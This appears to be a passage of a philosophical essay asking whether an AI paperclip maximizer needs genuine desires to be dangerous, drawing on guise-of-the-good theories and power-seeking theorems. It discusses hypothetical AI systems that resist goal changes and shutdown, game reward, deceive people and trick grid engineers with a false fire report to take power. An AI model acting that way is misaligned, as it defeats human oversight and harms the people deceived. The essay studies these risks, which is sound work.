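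Kokotajlo is much more worried about a takeover, but he also expects goals to vary with context. He compares AI systems to a company that pursues profit until a disaster strikes its town, and then turns to relief work. If the company were balancing the two aims, it would have been giving to disaster relief all along. He and two colleagues guessed the chance that such switching would feature prominently in the goals of an imagined AI system able to do a research engineer's job, giving 80%, 90% and 80%. He adds that goals may be stable only within a normal range of situations. Two friends with the same values can disagree completely about a strange thought experiment in a philosophy class, and either might have answered differently after seeing a different film the night before. A powerful system in a situation unlike its training might be just as unpredictable while still being very competent.

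An agent that understood what was good about its goal might know how to pursue it in a strange situation, just as a woman who likes her local library because it is quiet knows what to look for when she moves to a new town. But genuine desire is neither necessary nor sufficient for a goal to persist. Quinn's radio man sees nothing good in turning on radios, yet he feels the urge in every room he enters. And a participant in the discussion of Soares's post remarked that people let many of their wants come and go without trying to protect them. The participant's example was the wish to get outdoors every day, which lasts only while it seems worthwhile.

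Resistance to correction is harder to judge. *Two Tales* grants that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but this is only one consideration. A reviewer of Soares's post adds that a system could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and the second want could outweigh the first when they conflict. An agent that sees good in its goal might be more stubborn, as a zealot is, but it might also be easier to correct, since someone who pursues a thing because it seems good may stop when she learns that it isn't. Arguing that the goal isn't good wouldn't change a bare drive, although retraining the system might. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith 2025) argues that AI systems with motives quite alien to ours could still follow instructions safely in the cases that matter.

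The factory program suggests that the stable-goals view is too strict. The program's one job lasts a year, and it would take the town's electricity during that year even if its owner could set it to making staples the next. So a goal can be dangerous without persisting across contexts, if a single context lasts long enough. A defender of the view can reply that the owner chose this goal and can read it, whereas the takeover stories involve goals that survive training and testing unnoticed. That makes the factory program easier to catch, provided its owner checks in time.

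### Christiano's warning

Christiano remained concerned about the risk despite his objection to Soares. In the same exchange, he wrote that a system which gets high reward across many contexts is especially likely to want reward, or something that regularly goes with it. "Reward" here means the score a system gets in training. A desire for high scores is a candidate for a stable goal because it could be present in every task.

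In November 2026 Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals of their own and nobody can stop them. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview the following week, *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he said that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%.

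Some of his grounds are about speed and security. He told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He also fears that a dangerous system might leak or be stolen if its developers tried to delay it. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he expects the systems to have bad goals because developers reward a model for getting high marks rather than for helping people, and models are learning to game the marking. He illustrated this with an agent that deceived the people who got in its way. None of these grounds depends on whether a model sees anything good in high marks.

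They do depend on whether a model keeps pursuing reward after training ends. *Two Tales* points out that reward is defined only within training, so a model that wanted high reward on its current task would have no obvious motive to seize control after its release. It would first have to reinterpret "reward" as something in the outside world, such as a number stored in a particular data center, and then care about that number permanently. The essay calls this unlikely and compares the model to people who lose their faith, who don't usually devote their lives to what God would have wanted if he had existed. Kokotajlo and his colleagues disagreed widely, putting the probability that reward would feature prominently in their imagined system's goals at 50%, 5% and 20%.

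## How strong the guise of the good must be to rule out a desire for paperclips

A model that pursues high marks may see something good in them, or it may have only a bare drive to get them. The same is true of a machine that pursues paperclips. The guise of the good, the first step of the objection from desire, rules out a genuine desire for paperclips only if seeing something as good requires a lot. If it requires very little, the paperclip maximizer may well meet the condition.

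### A formal and a substantive reading

Tenenbaum, in *Appearances of the Good* (2007), holds that the good is the formal end of practical inquiry, much as truth is the formal end of theoretical inquiry. A woman who believes that it is raining thereby takes it to be true, without needing a second belief about truth. Similarly, if she wants to go out, then going out appears good to her, whether or not she has any thought about goodness. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, "good" here means something like "to be done". This formal reading doesn't restrict what can appear good to a particular list of things.

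The formal reading is still meant to go beyond Hobbes, because Tenenbaum holds that a desire, like a belief, can be wrong about its object. Orsi compares the odd statement "I want to use eye drops, but there is nothing good about using them" to "I believe it is raining, but it is false that it is raining". Some critics doubt that such a view is possible. They argue that the thesis is false if "good" means something definite, such as pleasure or knowledge, because we don't always aim at that, and trivial if "good" means whatever we aim at. Tenenbaum replies that a formal notion of the good can constrain how we reason about what to do without specifying which things are good.

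Elizabeth Anscombe set a stricter requirement, the substantive reading, in her book *Intention*. She imagined someone who says "I want a saucer of mud" but doesn't want it for anything. He says he just wants it, and that philosophers have taught him that anything can be an object of desire. Anscombe called this "fair nonsense". To make sense of the want, we need to hear what is desirable about the mud. Bond (1981), in *On Desiring the Desirable*, quotes her requirement that the good the man has in mind "must really be one of the many forms of good", though he may be wrong that the mud will provide it. We understand him if he thinks the mud will cure his rash, even if it won't, because health is worth having, but not if he wants it because it is mud.

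Tenenbaum points out that the saucer of mud is a poor test, because it is neither an action nor a state of affairs. It can't be an object of belief either. The maximizer's goal is a clear state of affairs, that there be as many paperclips as possible, so it avoids this problem. A better comparison is another standard example, the person who wants to count blades of grass and sees no point in it. Some philosophers find that desire unintelligible, while others find it merely unusual.

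### What each reading implies for the maximizer

On the formal reading, paperclips only have to appear to the maximizer as things to be made in order to appear good to it. They could appear that way, and the maximizer would then have a genuine desire for them, so the orthogonality thesis would hold even for desires.

A defender of the formal reading could reply that a machine's desires are only metaphorical. Orsi reports that Tenenbaum thinks something can conceive of an object as good if it moves in the right way from finding things attractive in some respect to settling on one of them. A toddler who is drawn to both the cake and the drum, and then goes for the cake, might qualify. The factory program might not, because it gives each plan a single total and feels no attraction to the options it rejects. But then it would have no desires whatever it counted, even if it counted cured patients.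 It would lack desires because of how it works, not because paperclips are pointless, so it would not support the claim that some ends are impossible for an intelligent agent to desire.

The substantive reading supports that claim, provided that being a paperclip is not itself a form of good. Defenders need a principled way to decide what is. Orsi asks why it should be acceptable for someone to see his enemy's destruction as good, but not the mere satisfaction of his own desires. Until someone answers questions like this, it is hard to be sure that paperclips are excluded. Even if they are, a machine might want them for the beauty of their regular shape, as a collector might, and most people count beauty as a form of good. That machine would genuinely desire something paperclips provide, and it could be just as dangerous.

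If the maximizer sees no beauty in paperclips either, the substantive reading implies that it doesn't desire them. That classifies the machine but doesn't yet establish what it can or can't do. Similarly, burglary under the old English common law could happen only at night, so a man who emptied a house at noon was not a burglar, but he had still taken the goods. The objector still has to show that the machine needs a genuine desire to find the power grid and take it over.

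So the first step of the objection faces a dilemma. The maximizer can probably meet a weak condition on desire. It fails a strong one, but we would need a further argument to show that this failure limits what the machine can do.

### Whether thought can be practical without the good

Boyle and Lavin's *Goodness and Desire* (2010) has the best material for making that further argument. They would reject the comparison with burglary, because they think the guise of the good is a truth about how thought can lead to action, not about how English speakers use the word "desire".

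They first try to explain why so many philosophers now find the thesis unnecessary. On the usual view, an intentional action is a bodily movement with the right mental causes, such as a desire and a belief. A thought about goodness then seems superfluous, since a desire could apparently move the body just as well without one.

Boyle and Lavin reply that it is hard, on this view, to specify what the desire is for. A man who wants to go to the store wants to get there by going there intentionally. Wanting to be there is not enough, because if a powerful wind blew him to the door, he would not have done what he wanted to do. Wanting to be on his way is not enough either, because he could want that without caring whether he arrives. So the usual view explains intentional action by a desire that we can describe only by mentioning intentional action. Boyle and Lavin admit that their opponents have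 some possible replies.

Their own account begins with explanations of one activity by a larger activity of the same subject. A cook is mixing eggs and flour because he is baking a cake, and a cat is crouching because it is stalking a bird. Rain doesn't fall because it is watering the garden. The explanation of the cook's mixing is true only if he takes it to be true, so he must know that he is mixing the eggs in order to bake a cake. He must therefore be able to ask what counts in favor of mixing them. "Good" names the standard for answers to that question, just as "true" names the standard for answers to whether it is raining. Someone without even an implicit grasp of this standard couldn't tell a relevant answer from an irrelevant one, and so couldn't deliberate.

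If this is right, a machine has to see good in an end to think about what to do. A maximizer that sees no good in making paperclips can only calculate what would lead to more of them.

However, the argument may allow more machines to desire paperclips than a critic of orthogonality would like. Boyle and Lavin tie an agent's good to the kind of thing it is. A living thing's powers sustain one another, as when eating lets an animal heal and healing lets it look for food. What is good for it depends on the ends those powers serve. Boyle and Lavin leave open whether the standard is the same for all rational beings or depends on the particular kind. If it depends on the kind, a very different kind of agent could have very different goods. A maximizer whose mines supplied its factories, and whose factories built the machines for its mines, would begin to resemble such a self-sustaining system.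 Paperclips might be to it roughly what seeds are to a plant.

They would probably answer that a rational life has goods of its own, such as friendship and justice, and is more than skill at satisfying given urges. They also observe that we can question any good, but only by appealing to other goods. For example, Thrasymachus in Plato's *Republic* attacks justice by arguing that the just person's life is cowardly and slavish, which assumes that courage and freedom are worth having. A machine with only one end has no other good to appeal to, which is a fair reason to doubt that it could reason about its end at all.

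But the cat doesn't reason about its ends either, and it still catches the bird. By Boyle and Lavin's own account, goal-directed activity is much more common than deliberation. Their argument could show that the maximizer doesn't deliberate in their sense. To show that it couldn't take the town's electricity, a defender would have to add that only deliberation can produce such a plan, which is a claim about planning that a theory of desire doesn't establish.

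### Animals and small children

A dog runs to the door when its owner comes home, and a baby turns towards its mother's voice. Both seem to act for a purpose, though neither has the concept of good. Defenders of the guise of the good deal with such cases in two main ways, and each has consequences for machines.

Some philosophers restrict the thesis. Joseph Raz applies it to intentions, which he thinks include a belief that the action has some value, but he doesn't claim this of every desire. Boyle and Lavin restrict it to rational agents. They say that an animal perceives and pursues particular things that are good for it without grasping that they are good for it. Many creatures would then want things, in the everyday sense, without seeing them as good. A critic of the objection can say that the maximizer is one of these creatures, something like an extremely capable animal. The premise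 that desire requires seeing something as good would then not apply to the maximizer, unless the objector could show that anything so capable must be a rational agent.

Others extend the thesis to animals and infants by requiring less of them. Tenenbaum holds that they conceive of what they want as good even though nothing in their minds represents it as good. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is puzzled by how anyone could conceive of something as good without a corresponding representation. Jennifer Hawkins, as Orsi describes her view, credits infants with "evaluative impressions", experiences in which a response such as grabbing a toy feels as if it makes sense. Saemi (2015), in *Aiming at the good*, extends the thesis with a teleological account, which explains desires and similar attitudes by what they aim at. He argues that this version includes animals, doesn't demand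 too much intellect, and allows people to do what they know to be bad.

Some of these conditions are easier for a machine to meet than others. Hawkins's version requires experience, so it would exclude a machine that feels nothing, whatever its goal, and this raises Searle's question about consciousness again. On a teleological account, what matters is what a state aims at, and the factory program's score is a fairly good candidate because its job is to direct the program towards paperclips.

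Oderberg (2014), in *Being and Goodness*, takes a still wider view from the scholastic tradition. He defines the good as the fulfillment of appetite, where an appetite is the natural tendency of any object, living or not, towards or away from some end state. The maximizer's drive might not count as an appetite, since the maximizer is an artifact and its tendencies may not be natural. But since even lifeless objects have appetites on this definition, it is not a promising basis for arguing that a machine has none.

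This is awkward for the objector. If a cat can meet the condition for desire, a machine may be able to meet it too. If only reflective adults can meet it, cats show that a creature can pursue things skillfully without meeting it.

### Wanting what one sees as bad

Many critics reject the guise of the good altogether, because people seem to want things they see nothing good in. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racket into his opponent's face, although he sees no value in the injury. Augustine wrote that he once stole a pear with no motive except wickedness. Michael Stocker, whom Boyle and Lavin quote, argued that when we are furious, envious or hurt, we often seek harm for its own sake. One of his examples is a person who has had such a bad day that he ruins the little he has achieved.

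Defenders have several replies. One treats desires as appearances. Smashing the racket into someone's face can still look attractive to a player who knows that it would be terrible, just as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows that it is straight. *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons and the Guise of the Good* (McCormack 2022) develops a view of this kind, on which a felt desire is either an awareness of value or an illusion of it. The reply is plausible for the squash player, but it also makes a desire for paperclips easier to imagine, because a machine able to detect value might be under a permanent illusion that paperclips are valuable.

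Another reply is to find a hidden good in what the person wants. Boyle and Lavin suggest that Stocker's angry people want to get even, and that this is a primitive form of the desire for justice. Anscombe said that Milton's Satan, who declares "Evil be thou my good", is really after the liberty of a will that submits to nobody. David Velleman complained that this would make him "a rather sappy Satan". The more freely defenders use this reply, the less they can be sure that nobody will find a hidden good in paperclips.

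Kieran Setiya's argument doesn't depend on examples. Suppose a man shoots a sheriff to avoid arrest. Avoiding arrest is his reason, in the sense that it explains what he did, and it may also be no good reason at all. Since both can be true, Setiya sees no obstacle to the man believing both as he fires. Tenenbaum answers that two claims can be true together even though nobody could sensibly believe both about himself. It may be raining while a man doesn't believe that it is, but he can't sensibly think "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining". This shows that Setiya's conclusion doesn't follow automatically, but not that the shooter's two beliefs conflict in the same way. If Setiya is right, the maximizer could take the electricity for the reason that it leads to more paperclips, and have no opinion about whether paperclips are worth making.

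None of these cases shows that an agent could see nothing good in anything it pursues. The squash player wants to win, to keep his friends and to get home for dinner, and he sees good in all three. Some defenders accept him as an exception and weaken the thesis to a generalization like "birds lay eggs", which is true even though many birds never lay one. But a paperclip maximizer could then be an exception too. Boyle and Lavin, who are stricter, describe perverse desires as a mutiny against the agent's judgment of what is good, and argue that a mutiny can't be an agent's normal condition. The maximizer has no such judgment, so its drive can't be a mutiny, and on their account the maximizer would be more like the cat than like Satan.

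## Whether power-seeking follows from a drive that gives no reasons

Bostrom's prediction that a machine will seek power requires a drive that ranks possible futures, and some ground for thinking that the ranking will favor power. According to the objection from reasons, the prediction also requires the machine to have reasons for what it does. A machine that sees nothing good in paperclips has no reason to make them, and so no reason to take over a power grid as a means of making them. But we can predict that a cat will crouch in the grass, because crouching helps it catch birds, without asking whether it has any reason to catch them.

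### Reasons that justify and means that work

The objection is about what McCormack calls normative reasons, which justify an action rather than just explain it. But an action can serve an end that nobody has any normative reason to pursue. Suppose a man enters the wrong address in a self-driving taxi and falls asleep. Nobody has any reason to go there, but the taxi still takes the highway, goes around a closed bridge and stops to charge its battery. Its software searches possible routes and selects the fastest, and anyone who knew the address could have predicted all three steps.

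Bostrom invites the objection when he writes that greater intelligence makes an agent better at spotting its "true instrumental reasons". But for the prediction to come true, the maximizer only has to recognize that controlling the grid would lead to more paperclips. That is a fact about electricity and factories, and it holds even if paperclips are worthless.

It is simpler to drop the word "reason" from Bostrom's wording than to defend it. The desire-based theories that McCormack discusses could justify the word, since they hold that wanting something itself gives one a reason to bring it about. But they help only if the maximizer's drive is a desire, which the objector denies.

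Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains instrumental goals through Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, in which something is necessary if a given end is to be achieved. Wood has no natural tendency to become a bed, but if a carpenter sets out to make one, the wood has to be stable and roughly level. Fourie regards AI systems as artifacts whose ends people impose through design, training and use. If a system has a long time to pursue such an end and resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become necessary even though no designer asked for it. This necessity is a relation between an end and what achieving it requires, so it does not imply deliberation or practical reason.

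This shows that a means can be required without being justified, but it doesn't show that anything will adopt that means. For example, a bed has to be level, but it doesn't level itself. In the taxi, the route search selects the means, and a dangerous machine would need something similar.

Most of the technical literature assumes that it has this. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow represents an agent's desires as a number for each way the world could be, and calls an act rational if no available act has a higher expected number. The factory program follows this rule. Anyone who thinks "rational" is too grand a word for this can replace it with "highest-scoring" without changing any of Gallow's results.

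Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the prediction of power-seeking also needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. He examines two accounts, one based on probability and the other on fit, and argues that neither supports a dangerous version of the prediction. If a program has an explicit score, its designers have settled what counts as promoting the goal, since the program takes whatever actions raise its expected score. The difficulty is more serious for a system whose goal we only infer from its behavior.

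### Urges and plans

A drive can lead someone to take means to an end without giving him reasons to take them, but not every drive does. Quinn's radio man turns on the radios he comes across, and in the more detailed version of the case he will enter a room to get at one. Nothing suggests that he would order radios from a catalog, guard them at night or hide from a doctor who could cure him. He is like someone with an itch, who scratches it but doesn't look for more itches and would welcome a cream that stopped them.

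A planner could be scored on how many radios are on in its town over the next year. Like Quinn's man, it would see no point in radios, but it would buy them, stock up on batteries and stop people from turning the radios off. If a doctor offered it a pill that would remove its interest in radios, it might predict that 50 radios would be on if it took the pill and 5,000 if it didn't, and so refuse.

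Quinn's man has an act-directed drive, which prompts him to do something in his current situation, while the planner has an outcome-directed drive, which ranks possible futures. A planner can also count its own acts as outcomes. If it scored futures by how many times it turned on a radio, it would need only one radio and would spend the year switching it off and on. It would still protect the radio and refuse the pill, because both affect the total.

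Bostrom's maximizer has an outcome-directed drive by stipulation, since its goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. A factory robot that bends any wire in front of it into a paperclip has an act-directed drive. An observer might not be able to tell them apart while the supply of wire is steady, but when the wire runs out, the robot stops and the maximizer looks for more.

An objector could argue that an agent will care about distant outcomes only if it sees some good in them. A music teacher who thinks people should hear more music might give radios to strangers, while Quinn's man has no interest in radios he will never see. This may well be true of people, but the planner pursues distant radios because its score counts them, and it needn't see any good in them. A genuine desire can also be about one's own actions, like the wish to keep a promise.

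Tarsney considers agents with preferences about their own acts. Such an agent could be so averse to seeking power that it would refrain even when power would bring about the results it likes best, so we can never be certain that an agent will seek power. But he thinks that if we know nothing about the agent, an attraction to power-seeking is as likely as an aversion, so the possibility of such preferences may not change whether agents tend to seek power overall. This reasoning applies only when we know nothing about the agent, and developers who train a system to dislike seizing control are trying to make the aversion more likely than the attraction.

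### Whether a drive protects itself

The planner refused the pill because taking it would have led to fewer radios. Bostrom thinks that, for software, keeping a goal matters even more than survival. A program can copy itself or move to another computer, so the loss of any one machine need not matter as long as something goes on pursuing the goal. He allows exceptions. An agent might change its goals to make its promises believable, to satisfy or frustrate other people's wishes about its goals, or to free the storage used by a part of its goal that will hardly ever matter. It might also have the goal of becoming a different kind of agent, such as a compassionate one.

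Gallow adds a stranger exception, in which Sia, his imaginary superintelligence, can best achieve her goal by changing it. She wants only to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing the left button makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one makes her want only to press the left.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to it. A woman who intends to run a marathon but never trains is failing to take the means to her end. But if she loses interest in marathons and then stops training, she never neglects the goal while she has it.

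This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a perfectly rational machine must keep its goals because it is rational. But it has the same limit as the objection from reasons, because it is about what rationality requires. Whether a machine will accept the pill depends on how it scores the future. A reply to the paper on the forum LessWrong suggests that people may well build systems that maximize the expected value of

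V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are future states of the world and V₀ is the standard of value the system has now. A system like this will resist a change of goal, because it judges the future after the change by its present standard. If it judged each state by whatever standard it had at the time, it might welcome a pill that made it love silence, since silence is easy to arrange. The reply predicts the first kind because humans are roughly like that, current AI systems seem a little like that, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful ones that aren't. An act-directed drive does neither of these sums, so it gives no protection against the pill.

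Even an agent whose desires are chosen at random tends to keep them in simple cases. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make her choose *a*. Gallow lets her care about whether her desires have changed, so there are three possible outcomes: keeping them and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. She changes them only if she values the third outcome more than both of the others. If we draw the three values independently from the same distribution, she does so one time in three.

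### A theorem about power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a more general result of this kind for Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is a simplified world with a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the current state and the action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. Later rewards may count for less, in which case a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward.

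They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of goals:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect if it starts in state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent has no control over it. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

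Suppose one action leads to one part of the world and a second action leads to another, and the first part contains a copy of the second. For any goal that makes the second action better, swapping the rewards between matching states gives a goal that makes the first action better. So among all the ways of assigning the same rewards to the states, at least as many favor the first action as favor the second. If the first part also offers something extra that could be worth having, more of them favor the first action than the second. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they say that optimal policies "tend to" keep options open.

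Another version of the result covers agents that maximize only their long-run average reward. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, while a running agent could settle in any of many states. So under most reward functions, it is best to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to avoid immediate capture by a ghost, even though most have nothing to do with the game's own scoring.

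A small case shows where the numbers come from. Suppose that switching off leads to one final outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. We draw a value for each of the four independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have no chance of occurring. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so

P(staying on is best) = 1 − 1/4 = 3/4

Shuffling the values among the outcomes gives the same answer. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to the four outcomes, and switching off gets the highest value in six of them, so the best outcome requires staying on 75% of the time. If an agent that stays on can reach 99 outcomes instead of three, that figure rises to 99%.

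The values are only numbers, so the arithmetic is the same whether or not the agent sees good in the outcomes. Turner and colleagues offer the theorem partly as an answer to people who suspect that fears of power-seeking AI come from imagining machines with human instincts. It succeeds as an answer, and it also shows that the link between goals and power doesn't require the agent to have any reason to pursue its goal.

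### From most goals to actual machines

The theorem is about optimal policies, which real systems rarely have. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They expect their main conclusions to extend to less-than-optimal agents, but say the results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI will seek power.

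The more powerful position is also not always the better choice. In one of their examples, an agent can go to a junction with three destinations or to one with only two of the three. If we draw each destination's value uniformly between 0 and 1 and look at the long run, the first junction has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3. But the first is a detour for most goals, and the second is the best choice with probability 2/3, because the agent needs the extra option only if it likes the third destination best.

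Thorstad argues that the theorem depends too much on how we count outcomes. He replaces the single state of being off with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent might count sheep, and which it can move around freely but never leave. In the small case, if nine ways of counting sheep replace the one way of being off, the probability that staying on is best falls from 3/4 to 3/12, or 1/4. So either we can make AI safe by offering it plenty of pointless options, or a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states alike and we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states.

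That is a strong reason not to read the three-quarters figure as a forecast. But it shouldn't reassure us about a machine we know to be a paperclip maximizer, because every state in Dreamland contains the same number of paperclips, far fewer than it could.

Thorstad's other main objection is to counting the ways values could be shuffled. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, and robbing, blackmailing and murdering her at −100, −150 and −500. If these values were shuffled among the four acts, three-quarters of the arrangements would have him commit a crime. This doesn't show that he is law-abiding by luck, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Training doesn't assign an AI's values at random either. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage a bad kind of power-seeking.

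Thorstad is right that counting possible goals does not give the probability that a trained system will have one of them. But we know much less about how training shapes a machine's goals than about how children grow up, so his example doesn't show that we can trust training. Tarsney also says that he has given no argument for treating real AI goals as random, but he observes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

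### Options, survival and power over people

Gallow accepts random goals for the sake of argument and still finds much less of a tendency to seek power than Bostrom predicted. He lets Sia, his hypothetical AI, care about everything that distinguishes one future from another, including what she does to get there. If her desires are random, she is then equally likely to prefer either act in a one-off choice between any two. For example, she is as likely to prefer continuing a calculation as stopping to take control of the world's computers.

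This is consistent with the figure of three-quarters. Staying on is best that often because it leaves three plans open, and the agent can pick its favorite. Gallow finds the same bias towards acts that allow more choices later, but he shows that it isn't a bias towards staying alive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Random desires make her more likely to play, because only playing can lead to further choices.

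Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, at least if the random values follow a bell curve. If anything, this bias makes an agent less likely to improve itself, since it can't easily foresee what it will do once it is much more intelligent. He concludes that these biases are real but do not on their own make catastrophe likely.

Tarsney is more favorable to Bostrom. He drops the assumption that goals are rewards on states, and says that an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for different outcomes. A dead agent has only one set of probabilities, the set that follows from doing nothing. If a living agent could get the same set by doing nothing, survival never leaves it with less power. Given a direct choice between two positions, one of which offers everything the other does and more, a randomly chosen agent is more likely than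 not to pick the one that offers more. This argument treats being dead and being idle as equivalent, whereas Gallow lets the agent care about the difference.

But many positions can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the others will choose the first position, because there it can avoid that outcome for certain. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent to the rest will choose the second, because its chance of success is 1/4 instead of 1/9. We can't tell which position a random agent will choose without knowing more about its goals.

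Tarsney thinks the prediction that agents will seek power is much more useful if an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Such a chance would attract almost any agent that maximizes a score, unless its prospects were already excellent or it would have to give up a great deal to try. So how strongly we should expect power-seeking depends on how much power is within reach, and neither theory of desire helps us estimate that.

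Power in these theorems also differs from power over people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, all so polite that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking it from the others. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, and Thorstad objects that wanting to keep some options open is very different from being willing to disempower humanity to do it.

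Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may seek power without destroying all its rivals, because it may give at least a little weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. We can reasonably hope for this from an agent with many concerns, but not from the machine in the objection from reasons, which has one drive and sees good in nothing. Seeing good in other things keeps Thorstad from robbing banks, so one of the best reasons to expect an agent to stop short of catastrophe doesn't apply to a maximizer without genuine desires.

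### Survival as a subgoal

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton believes that an intelligent agent able to create subgoals "will realize that it needs to survive" to achieve the goals we gave it. He told Quanta Magazine that it would therefore derive the goal of surviving even if nobody had given it that goal. Bostrom makes the same argument, but only about agents whose goals extend some way into the future and who can help achieve those goals by continuing to exist.

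Melanie Mitchell answers that if you ask someone for a cup of coffee, she doesn't try to accumulate all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop her. Stuart Russell uses the same example to make the opposite point, remarking that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Both points are right. Seizing power would only delay the coffee, just as Gallow's Sia would delay a delivery of milk if she stopped to improve her own mind, but someone who finds the kitchen locked will look for the key. How many precautions an agent takes depends on how long its task lasts, what might interfere and what else it cares about. Mitchell's example shows that having a goal doesn't automatically lead an agent to seek power. It is weaker evidence about a machine with one open-ended goal, because the person fetching coffee has many other things she would rather do than seek power.

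Mitchell also points out that nobody expects Sora, a video generator, to worry about being shut off before it finishes. But Sora makes no plans about the world outside the video, so it isn't the kind of agent Hinton describes.

The Quanta essay concludes from Di Paolo's account of caring that self-preservation has to be the core goal, not a subgoal. This goes further than Di Paolo's own remark that a system that intrinsically cared would care more about existing than about completing our tasks. His remark may be true of caring, but a system can protect something without caring about it. A chess program guards its king because losing the king loses the game. A planner could similarly guard its power supply because losing power would stop it from reaching its goal, and engineers would find it just as hard to turn off as a system that cared about existing.

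Di Paolo's account does count against Hinton's stronger statement that AI systems "want to survive like we do". Survival as a subgoal matters only while it serves another goal, and most people's wish to live is not conditional in this way. The factory program would let its owner switch it off if a replacement were ready to make more paperclips, or once its year had ended. Designers can make use of this, and Fourie suggests shortening the period over which AI systems plan, so that they have less need to preserve themselves or gather resources.

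Hinton's argument also assumes that the agent will *realize* that it needs to survive. The taxi stops to charge because its engineers thought about batteries, but a machine that nobody had told about off switches would have to pick them out from everything else in the building and work out for itself that they matter.

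## Whether finding the right means requires judging the end

A machine that nobody had told about off switches could find one by tracing its power supply. The switch matters only if somebody might press it, and to predict that, the machine has to know what the engineers care about. It could know this without caring about any of it, and without asking whether its own goal, such as making paperclips, justifies causing a blackout. The example is therefore weaker support than it may seem for the view, held by some philosophers, that flexible intelligence needs a grasp of value.

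### Three kinds of evaluation

Suppose the factory program needs the grid's engineers out of their control room for ten minutes. It could report a fire in the building, announce that their bonuses are ready to collect, or invite them to a lecture on paperclips. If it knows what the engineers value, it can predict that they will run from a fire, may leave to collect a bonus and will ignore the lecture. It can then rank the messages by how many paperclips each is likely to produce, given that a report of a fire will also bring the fire department. The program can choose the best message without judging the end itself, which would mean asking whether more paperclips justify leaving a town in the dark.

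Longer dealings with people make the same demands on a larger scale. If a supplier asks what all the steel is for, the program needs an answer the supplier will accept. Swindlers are good at finding such answers, and one who sells a widow shares in a nonexistent mine may understand her fears for her children better than an honest broker does.

People need to judge ends mainly when their ends conflict. A hospital manager choosing between shorter waiting lists and a new cancer ward can't just rank the means, because no agreed measure covers both. A machine with one measurable end never faces this kind of choice, but most of us face it all the time, which may be why good planning and good judgment about ends seem inseparable to us.

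A critic could reply that we learn what others value partly by valuing things ourselves. A swindler, for example, understands his victims' fear partly because he has been afraid himself. On this view, someone who had never cared about anything would have to rely on what he had been taught about other people's values, and would do well only until he met a case it didn't cover. This claim about how minds learn is harder to dismiss than the claim that every plan includes a judgment of its own goal.

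### Reflecting on a goal and keeping it

Müller and Cannon thought a machine flexible enough to leave the game of Go and rob a bank would also be able to question its goal. They considered four reasons it might still pursue that goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to reflect but never do so, reflect but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the revision.

Häggström rejects the first explanation because a superintelligence is by definition at least as good as we are at every important kind of thinking. He rejects the last because, in AI theory, a goal is whatever a system acts to achieve. He leaves open how often a machine would reflect on its final goal. People reflect on their goals more than other animals do, which may suggest that a more intelligent being would do so even more, but how often it does so could also depend on the machine's design.

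Häggström's main argument is that reflection would run into the same obstacle as any other attempt to change the goal. A paperclip maximizer wondering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would still compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't use some more fundamental measure of value. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its goal would have been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier.

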